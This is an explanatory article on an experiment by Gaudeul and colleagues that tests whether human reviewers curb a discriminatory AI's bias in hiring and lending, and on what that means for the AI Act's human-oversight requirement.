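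The low rate also makes it difficult to judge whether telling people about the bias helped. An effective warning would have made them follow the discriminatory AI less than the fair one, but they already relied on the AI too little for a warning to reduce it much.

The results for the quality of people's choices show that ignoring advice differs from filtering it. The average applicant completed 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

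| | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: sums completed by applicants people chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: sums completed by applicants the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by applicants people chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: points repaid by applicants the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Professionals working alone chose no better than chance, and neither AI improved their choices. In the hiring task, they lost little by ignoring the fair AI, because the applicants it recommended were about average. The discriminatory AI recommended better applicants, but the models had been trained on the results of the same people they were judging, so they would probably do worse with new applicants.

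### Effects on discrimination

Without AI, participants tended to favour women over men and Germans over Italians. These preferences came mainly from human resources staff, as bankers showed no clear preference by gender or nationality. The overall preference for women disappeared with the fair AI, while choices shifted towards men and Germans with the discriminatory AI.

It's less clear whether the discriminatory AI put women at an overall disadvantage. The report's detailed results show a smaller bias against men, but its summary and the conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, say that the bias against men became a bias against women. The breakdown by participants' gender partly explains the discrepancy: men's choices switched from favouring women to favouring men, while the effect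 on women's choices was weaker.

The fair AI didn't remove every bias. German participants still favoured German applicants when they used it, so using a model that ignores nationality doesn't stop reviewers from considering it.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight doesn't prevent discrimination when the AI is discriminatory. Some of the AI's bias did affect people's choices. But the reviewers rejected so much of the AI's advice that they prevented most of the discrimination that would have occurred if an employer had let the AI decide alone.

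Even an influence this small can matter. If an AI always recommended the man and reviewers chose him 55% of the time, the impact ratio for women would be 45/55, or .82, just above the warning threshold.

The experiment gives mixed evidence on selective adherence. The conference paper concludes that people followed the discriminatory AI more when its preferences matched their own. But participants' stated preferences predicted their choices about equally well whichever AI they used, and when they used none. If people who preferred men had followed the AI's preference for men while others ignored it, the two groups' choices should have differed more with the discriminatory AI. The report also contradicts itself on whether the AI's preference for Germans influenced German or Italian participants more.

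### What the professionals said

Participants rated the discriminatory AI as no less fair than the fair one, even though the researchers had explained the difference. Those who said they had relied on the AI weren't more likely to have followed it.

The professionals' own preferences were also a concern. When they rated the importance of each characteristic before making any choices, only 17% called gender irrelevant and only 10% called nationality irrelevant.

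The researchers then interviewed 13 participants, who were positive about using AI to process data but more doubtful about letting it guide decisions, especially on qualities such as interview performance. They believed they were better than AI at judging individual cases. Several wanted to know how the AI had reached its grades, and participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override it. They also said they couldn't judge the AI's performance, or their own, without learning how their choices had turned out.

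Most didn't know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination. When an employer's interests conflicted with fairness, they tended to put the employer first. One German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted company strategy.

Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these views are, but the views point to a problem that Article 14 doesn't address. A reviewer may notice a bias, have the power to override it and choose not to.

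The experiment is also limited because adding up numbers for five minutes is a poor substitute for a job, and real recruiters don't usually see applicants' income. Participants didn't have to defend their choices to a manager or a rejected applicant. However, they were professionals whose choices affected their own pay and the applicants', so the experiment tests the legal safeguard better than most experiments with laypeople do.

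### Safeguard or false assurance

Supporters of human review value it for more than correcting bias. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, also connects oversight with accountability and empathy. Someone has to answer for a decision, and a person can respond to circumstances that a model wasn't built to consider. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, similarly considers human judgment indispensable in ambiguous lending cases. In hiring, a recruiter might learn that an applicant left work for two years to care for a parent, when the model's data shows only a gap in employment.

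Kaya and Bogers found in Denmark that human reviewers can also produce fairer results than the tool alone. Without reviewers, nobody would catch an obvious error, such as a tool rejecting every applicant because it can't read their files.

Relying on human review as a safeguard can make a biased tool seem acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that such policies give a false sense of security and shift responsibility from the institutions that adopt algorithms to the people who operate them. A vendor can say that the recruiter makes the decision, while the recruiter assumes that someone has tested the tool. Sharma and Molamohammadi describe a similar problem for employers, who are legally responsible for algorithms they often can't inspect.

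These arguments are mostly about different tasks, since reviewers don't need to detect a statistical pattern to explain a decision or hear an appeal. An appeal also gives them the applicant's side of the story, which they lacked the first time. But it helps only people who know they can appeal and choose to, and an applicant who receives a standard rejection may never learn that a tool was involved.

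Correcting group bias is much harder, and the evidence on it doesn't support exempting a tool just because a person makes the final choice. A law could require human review for accountability and appeals but still make employers test the tool and measure selection rates after the review. Gaudeul and colleagues make similar recommendations, including monitoring outcomes regularly, giving reviewers clearer guidance on overriding AI and providing a way for them to justify their overrides.

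Requiring recruiters to explain only the recommendations they reject could backfire. Accepting a recommendation becomes the easier choice, so recruiters may follow the tool more often. An employer could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those where the recruiter agreed with the AI.
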